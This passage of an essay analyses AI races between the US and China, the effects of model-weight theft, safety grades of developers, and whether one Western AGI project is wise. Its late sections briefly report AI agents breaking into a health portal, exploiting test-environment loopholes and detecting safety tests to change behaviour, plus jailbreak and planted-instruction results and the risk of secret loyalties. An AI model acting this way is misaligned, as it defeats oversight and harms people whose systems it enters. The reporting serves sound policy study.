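A spy who steals a model also learns how capable it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public, which could happen if espionage made secrecy impossible. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because skipping precautions wouldn't change who wins, but states that learn they are close drop their precautions to win.

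In the main example, publicity makes the race safer if decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is higher. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safest when states knew nobody's capability, not even their own. With two states, an enmity of 0.8 and random capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average risk of 37.5 percent if neither state knows any capability, 63 percent if each knows only its own, and 59 percent if each knows both. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that they matter more compared with cutting corners, the figures are 0, 27 and 35 percent. Learning the rival's capability as well as one's own therefore lowers the risk in the first case but raises it in the second.

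A false belief about the gap can also be dangerous. In 1957, Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40. Better American espionage could have prevented some of this rush.

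Accurate news can speed up a race too. President Eisenhower had underestimated the Soviet satellite program, so he had not treated the American one as urgent. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which revealed how close the race was. The United States sped up and launched its own satellite less than four months later.

Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one historical case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the cases illustrate their theory but don't test it. Building missiles faster is also different from building them less safely. But the missile race is a good reason to doubt that keeping a rival ignorant always calms it. If China's leaders overestimated a secret American project, they might hurry more than they would if their spies had copied the model and tested it.

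Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can contribute to a disaster, for example because both states run dangerous tests. Both states take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions matter more, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. A thief running a stolen AGI would create the same problem, because the owner's precautions would no longer be enough to prevent a disaster.

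They find a similar effect when one state cares less about disasters than the other. They expect democracies to care more than autocracies, so a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. If that is right, a careful leader could take fewer precautions after a careless rival steals its weights and catches up.

### A follower with little to lose

A smaller lead can make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states use a new technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If two states are very hostile to each other, a follower that isn't too far behind may gamble on an immature technology because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

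An example with invented numbers and the same payoffs as before shows why. A follower that tries an immature AGI now has a 40 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 40 percent chance of failing while its rival wins safely. If it waits, it is certain to lose. A weaker follower making the same attempt is just as likely to cause a disaster but has only a 3 percent chance of winning. A follower that has drawn level has an even chance of winning safely if it waits.

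| Follower's position | Enmity | Payoff if it gambles | Payoff if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind but capable | 0.8 | **0.48** | 0.20 |
| Behind but capable | 0.2 | 0.72 | **0.80** |
| Far behind and weak | 0.8 | 0.18 | **0.20** |
| Level | 0.8 | 0.48 | **0.60** |

The follower gambles only when it is hostile, behind and still able to win. Once it is level with the leader, it has a good chance of winning without gambling.

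Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a smaller lead makes the race more dangerous if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if the follower isn't very capable. In those cases, the follower leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up.

The effect of theft therefore depends on how far behind the follower is before and after it. Theft may stop a hostile, capable state from gambling if it brings that state fully level, but it may also lead a follower that had no hope of competing to start gambling by making it capable enough to try. Because the leader keeps improving its model, the thief will often end up a few months behind rather than level, which may be the most dangerous gap.

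In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader always knows how tempted the follower is and cuts its own safety just enough to stay ahead. Any disaster therefore comes from the leader, and a larger lead always reduces the danger until the leader can be completely safe and still win. But if a desperate follower might launch a dangerous AGI before the leader finishes, the leader can't prevent a disaster by being careful.

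Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making the riskiest technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even do harm, if states have so far chosen not to use them. A government that would never run an AGI with a 20 percent chance of disaster might run one with a 5 percent chance. So a state that stole the owner's safety methods along with the weights might become more willing to use the model, although each use would be less dangerous.

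### Spies, chips and companies

None of these published models includes the theft of a finished AI system, though Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest espionage as a subject for later research. The extension above treats theft as a fixed probability, which is crude. In reality, states would choose how much to spend on spying and on security, and the leader might spend more if it expected to win.

The models also leave out what happens after an AGI is stolen. In the extension, the thief permanently becomes the winner's equal, but a thief with few chips would soon fall behind again. Theft would then hurt the winner less and help the loser less, so the prospect of theft would do less to reduce the pressure to race. The models also leave out preventive attacks by states that have fallen behind, which could make a large lead dangerous even if the leader used all of it to work on safety.

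Each state in the models is a single decision-maker, but the formula can also describe competition between companies. Suppose two American companies are two months apart and complete safety would take 20 months, so *D* is 0.1. Even with an enmity of only 0.2, the risk of disaster is 50 percent. A 24-month lead over China would not reduce that risk unless the government stopped the two companies from racing each other.

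None of the models includes AI that speeds up its own development. If AI does this, a lead of 0.1 could grow to 0.4 without any extra effort by the leader. An early theft would then do more damage than the formula suggests, because the leader would lose both its lead and the growth it could have expected.

### Sharing instead of stealing

A follower can also get a leader's technology through a deal. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes an agreement in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. For AI, the United States might share medical and scientific systems with China if China agreed not to build superintelligence.

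The follower would have little reason to trust a leader that offered to pay it not to race. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it could stop paying, and the follower would be too weak to respond. If the leader paid everything at the start, the follower could take the money and keep racing. If the leader shares technology instead, the follower keeps learning, so it can still threaten to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. Stafford and Trager find that a technology-sharing deal can work even if neither side monitors the other perfectly.

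One study finds that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Presumably, a follower that is too far behind can't make a credible threat, while one that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give up.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He also takes the nuclear nonproliferation regime as his model, but he would wait until the United States is clearly going to win before offering China a deal. By then China may be too far behind to have anything to bargain with, and the United States would have little reason to keep its promises. If Stafford and Trager are right, the best time for an offer is earlier, while China is behind but could still cause trouble by racing.

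Theft could ruin such a deal by making the gap too small, or by giving the follower what the leader had meant to trade. It could also make a deal possible by narrowing a gap that had been too wide for one, though the leader would then have to bargain with a state that had just stolen from it. Good security gives the leader more control over what it shares and when, so it has more to offer in exchange for restraint.

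## Which actor should be first if its model may be stolen

Most formal models of races treat the rivals as equally trustworthy, but few people see the United States and China that way. How much it matters which country builds AGI first depends partly on how long that country can keep others from getting its model.

### What being first is worth

Suppose someone trusts country A more than country B. To them, a world where only A has AGI is worth 100, one where only B has it is worth 20, and one where both have it is worth 50. This example and its numbers are invented.

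If theft is impossible, A finishing first is worth 80 points more than B finishing first. Suppose instead that the loser has an 80 percent chance of stealing the winner's AGI soon afterwards. The expected value is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 if A finishes first and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 44 if B does, a difference of 16.

| Chance that B steals from A | Chance that A steals from B | Value of both having AGI | A first | B first | Difference |
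|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 80% | 80% | 50 | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| 80% | 20% | 50 | 60 | 26 | 34 |
| 20% | 80% | 50 | 90 | 44 | 46 |
| 80% | 80% | 110 | 108 | 92 | 16 |

If A guards its model badly and B guards its own well, the difference is 34. This is larger than 16 because B would probably keep its AGI to itself if it won. So B's good security is a reason to want A to be first, even if A's security is poor.

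Someone who favors a balance between the two countries might value a world where both have AGI at 110. For this person, the possibility of theft raises the expected value of A finishing first from 100 to 108. But the difference in expected value between A finishing first and B finishing first is still 16. When both countries are equally likely to lose their models, the value of being level cancels out of that difference, so people who disagree about balance can still agree about how much it matters who wins.

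The example leaves out time. Suppose A needs 12 months to finish its AGI if it is careful and 8 if it hurries, while B would need 20 months without theft. B's spies copy the model a month after A finishes it, so B has AGI after 13 months if A was careful and after 9 if A hurried. Hurrying leaves A's lead at one month, but A loses four months of safety work and B gets AGI four months earlier. Hurrying would make sense only if A could do something decisive in that month, or if B was about to finish its own AGI.

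Differences in safety can also reverse the order of preference. Say A has skipped so many precautions that its AGI has only a 60 percent chance of being safe, while B's would have a 90 percent chance, and a disaster is worth 0. Without theft, A finishing first is worth 60 and B finishing first is worth 18. If the loser has an 80 percent chance of stealing the model and runs it as safely as the winner, A finishing first is worth 36 and B finishing first is worth about 40. Someone who much prefers A should then want B to finish first, because B is more careful and both countries will probably end up running the winner's model.

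A thief who steals a model's weights also gets the model's goals, but not the owner's monitoring, filters or account bans. A leader that expects a theft therefore has more reason to work on the model's goals before finishing the model, and less reason to count on fixing problems later.

### Intentions and checks on power

The argument for a democratic lead depends on elections, courts and a free press restraining the winner. The United States has these and China doesn't, which is a large advantage if they still work once someone has AGI.

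American companies can also refuse their government. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A Chinese company could hardly do this in public. But the index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. When pressed about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike in the war with Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Refusing a contract is a weaker check if the company can't see what its customers do under the contracts it accepts.

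Anthropic says the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Alibaba and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, deny American allegations that they have military ties.

### Safety practice

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine developers for its index, using evidence up to June 2026. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

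| Developer | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
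| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the American developers' grades average about 1.8 and the Chinese developers' about 0.7. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice the gap between the two countries' averages, so which American company is first matters to someone who wants a careful developer to lead. The grades also depend on openness, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will score badly. Of the three Chinese developers, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey.

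Chinese companies publish few safety results for their AI models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found safety results for 31, and only nine of those models had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier language model with published tests for all three main dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

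SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, though the leading ones publish safety reports for some of their major models. It also counted each version and size of a model separately and didn't treat a test of the main model as covering the others, which makes the share look smaller. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the firm warned against using its figures to rank companies by safety. DeepSeek says that it evaluates its models' safety and has testers attack them, so it may have results that outsiders can't see.

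### Anthropic's figures about its competitors

Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so its evidence about them needs checking. Its most striking figure is that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests. This matches the original source, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, got the figure from the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, so Anthropic didn't pick the worst one. CAISI also found that AI agents built on this model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

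But these tests, published in September 2025, cover a single Chinese developer, and the 94 percent figure is for one common method of bypassing safeguards. CAISI's job includes advancing American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary presented its results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The tests also measure how easily people can misuse a model, not whether its developer could keep control of an AGI.

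DeepSeek may not be representative of other Chinese developers. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that, according to DeepSeek's own technical papers, attackers get past its models' safeguards up to three times as often as those of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Alibaba isn't clearly safe either. Researchers at the China Media Project got one of its Qwen models to explain how to make several weapons and drugs, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before.

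Anthropic also cites an independent test from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about weapons of mass destruction than American models did. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a later British and American test, in which Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results can't be used to compare safeguards. The more important difference is that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days. If a developer published an AGI's weights, everyone would have access to them and nobody would need to steal them. But Anthropic itself says Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private, and a government that understood an AGI's value would probably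 forbid its release.

Anthropic's selection is one-sided, but the original sources broadly support its point that the leading American companies test more, publish more and make their models harder to misuse.

They have also had the worst known accidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Australia says an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal. Chinese models show some of the same behavior. Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed test environment. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several Chinese models can recognize safety tests and change their behavior, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. OpenAI's Astra could often recognize tests too. The leader meets each new danger first, so its practices may be inadequate even if they are better than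 a follower's.

### Guarding the weights

The best American companies are probably still two security levels below the level needed to stop a top-priority Chinese operation. Nobody has published a similar estimate for Chinese companies, but those that give their weights away have had little reason to learn how to protect them.

China may find it easier to keep a secret once it decides to. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so a spy would have fewer people to recruit. The Chinese government can also restrict what researchers publish and where they travel with less resistance than an American government would face. If China is better at keeping secrets, the row of the table where A has an 80 percent chance of losing its model and B has a 20 percent chance may be close to the truth. Poor security would then be the weakest part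 of the case for an American lead, though China's better security would also be a stronger reason not to let China win.

### Willingness to stop

American companies have slowed down for weeks at a time, but they are moving away from promises to do more on their own. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now say they would support a slowdown or pause only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of them has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

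Chinese companies mostly leave such decisions to their government. The institute's reviewers called this "complete passivity", though it means one order from Beijing could stop all of them. Such an order seems unlikely for now. According to Thorbecke, China published a safety framework in September 2026 that describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether this could escape human control. But SemiAnalysis notes that the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that worry Americans.

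China is building institutions that could help a government decide when to stop. CAICT, a state-affiliated research academy, invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. China also has a counterpart to the American and British AI institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the Chinese institute's main task was to represent the country abroad and that it didn't seem set up to test frontier models.

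The American government might not feel safe enough to stop even if its lead grew. Qian argues that when tests show China behind, Americans start to worry about other Chinese strengths, such as electricity or talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn that power into AI. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

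### An American lead seen from elsewhere

China is already in the position that Anthropic fears for the United States, because a company in a rival country was first to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos. One Chinese security analyst compared his country to someone sharpening swords while the other side sets up a machine gun. *China narrows AI gap as US debates risks* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI makes it easier to find software flaws and use them as weapons. Beijing has called some American warnings about AI "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as attempts to hold China back. Its leaders want technological self-reliance, control of the risks and a global framework for governing AI.

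Countries with no AGI project of their own have different interests from the United States and China. To use invented numbers, they might value an American monopoly at 60, a Chinese one at 30, and a world with two suppliers at 70, because they could bargain with both. They would then prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but would like it even better if China stole the American model afterwards. In June 2026, the United States gave them a reason to want a second supplier when it cut off all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

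Some people outside China want it to take the lead in governing AI. An article in *Nature* urged other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and plans to base in Shanghai. Lingua Sinica replied that a government that favors regulation so strongly should explain why its companies' models so readily give out instructions for making weapons. But a country can join such a body without trusting China with an AGI, and can want China to take part in common rules while hoping that it doesn't reach AGI first.

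### One Western project or several

Even someone who is sure the United States should be first has to decide who in the United States should build AGI. At present several companies compete. The government could instead merge them or shut down all but one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who write about AI governance, examine this choice in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*

A single project should be harder to steal from. There would be fewer security systems to break into, the project could spend more on each, and the government would probably protect it as it protects its own secrets. But a national AGI project would be a more tempting target, and China might try harder to steal from it and start sooner, before its defenses were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones together. Hadshar and Davidson expect both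 better security and more determined attempts to steal the weights, and they don't know which effect is greater.

They think centralizing would help more against weak thieves than against China. If theft became twice as difficult, many criminal groups and small states would give up, but China has the money, skill and strongest motive to continue.

One reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose three companies are nearly level and each has a 30 percent chance of having its model stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 66 percent. A single project would then be safer even if the extra attacks raised its risk to 50 percent. But if the government helped each company cut its risk to 10 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 percent, and the three companies would be safer than that single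 project. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to be able and willing to provide or require this kind of security. It had not done so by late 2026.

A merger would reduce racing among American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Companies now compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and examining each other's models, and a merger would end that. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling chips would speed up the American project, but bureaucracy would slow it down, and China might centralize too. A project founded to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even if it had a longer lead.

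### Power inside the leading state

Power concentration is what turns Hadshar and Davidson against a single project. They list several ways it would weaken the limits on whoever ran it:

- No competitor would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- The project wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep customers, so everyone else would fall further behind it.
- It would work closely with the government, which would remove another independent center of power.
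- Its managers could more easily give the AI secret loyalties, meaning a hidden tendency to serve them, because few outsiders would know enough to notice.

Together, these would make it easier for a small group to seize power in the United States, and perhaps to keep it permanently. Lawmakers could impose checks, or let many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a monopoly would follow such rules only as long as someone could enforce them, while a company in a competitive market has to serve customers to survive. Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a plan they think would still work once the project became very powerful.

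Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes the problem worse, because a rushed project would work in secret and without public input. They think an AI with this much power would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. A race leaves little time to agree on such principles.

Strong security can increase the danger of a plot by insiders, because the measures that keep out Chinese spies, such as small teams, isolated buildings and strict secrecy, also keep out journalists, legislators and competitors who might notice the plot. A theft of the weights would give a foreign government the means to resist the plotters, but it would do little to help American citizens resist them unless the weights became public, in which case terrorists would have them too.

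Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is probably harmful on balance, though they are very unsure. They would reconsider if only a single project could be made secure enough, if regulation couldn't restrain racing among companies, if China turned out to be unable to speed up in response, or if there were a convincing design for limiting a single project's power. A higher estimate of the danger from AI itself would also change their conclusion because, as another reader pointed out, who controls the project matters little if nobody can control the AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many other estimates.

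Hadshar and Davidson thought it feasible to regulate racing between Western companies. That part of their case is now weaker, because the companies have since loosened their pledges and the president has rejected a slowdown. This doesn't make a single project more attractive, because the same government would run it. One reader feared that Trump would appoint someone who ignored the dangers. Hadshar and Davidson accept that both arrangements need a competent government to go well.

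Another reader said that centralizing would slow AI progress a great deal, citing fusion research, which lost momentum after governments put most of their money into one reactor design. Someone else replied that a lack of better materials had held fusion back. A slower project would help those who want more time for safety research, provided that China doesn't overtake it.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with those who think a single project is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can share the market and both make money. The government can also control AI companies through contracts and rules without merging them.

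They care more about how well projects are run than how many there are, and they suggest some ways to combine central and separate development. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Or companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The leader might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. This would limit the leader's power, but every buyer would hold weights that a spy could copy, so the buyers would need good security too. A central body that only approved training runs wouldn't need to hold any weights.

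### An international project

The case for an international project is that rival states would have less reason to steal an AGI they already shared, or to attack the place where scientists were building it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) discusses an international body that would be the only one able to develop the most advanced AI.

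The idea goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which preceded America's failed 1946 offer to give up its atomic bombs. The report concluded that countries could not rely on inspecting each other, and proposed that an international authority control every stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The equivalent for AI would be controlling the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would then only have to find out who had large numbers of chips, which is easier than working out what each country was training on them.

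Controlling chips would also limit what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it wouldn't make them useless, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Countries in a shared project might keep secret projects of their own and tell their scientists to bring home what they learned. A reader of Hadshar and Davidson's article expected this, and doubted that governments would put more effort into the shared project than into the secret ones.

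Whoever controlled the international body would have as much power as the head of a national monopoly. A state or a group of states might take it over and exclude the rest, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expect poorer countries to hesitate to trust richer ones with it. They describe two possible safeguards. Training could require digital keys held by several major powers, so that any one of them could block it, or the members could build the data centers where each major power could easily destroy them.

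These safeguards control training better than use. A state that stole a finished model could run it on its own hardware without anyone's key, and bombing the shared data centers wouldn't destroy the stolen copy.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology they had no substitute for. Agreements to keep a technology from spreading to more countries have a much better record, but such an agreement would leave the United States and China racing each other. An international project also becomes harder to negotiate as one country pulls ahead, because the leader has more to give up. If the leader expected spies to take its model anyway, it might be more willing to share a model on terms it had helped to set.
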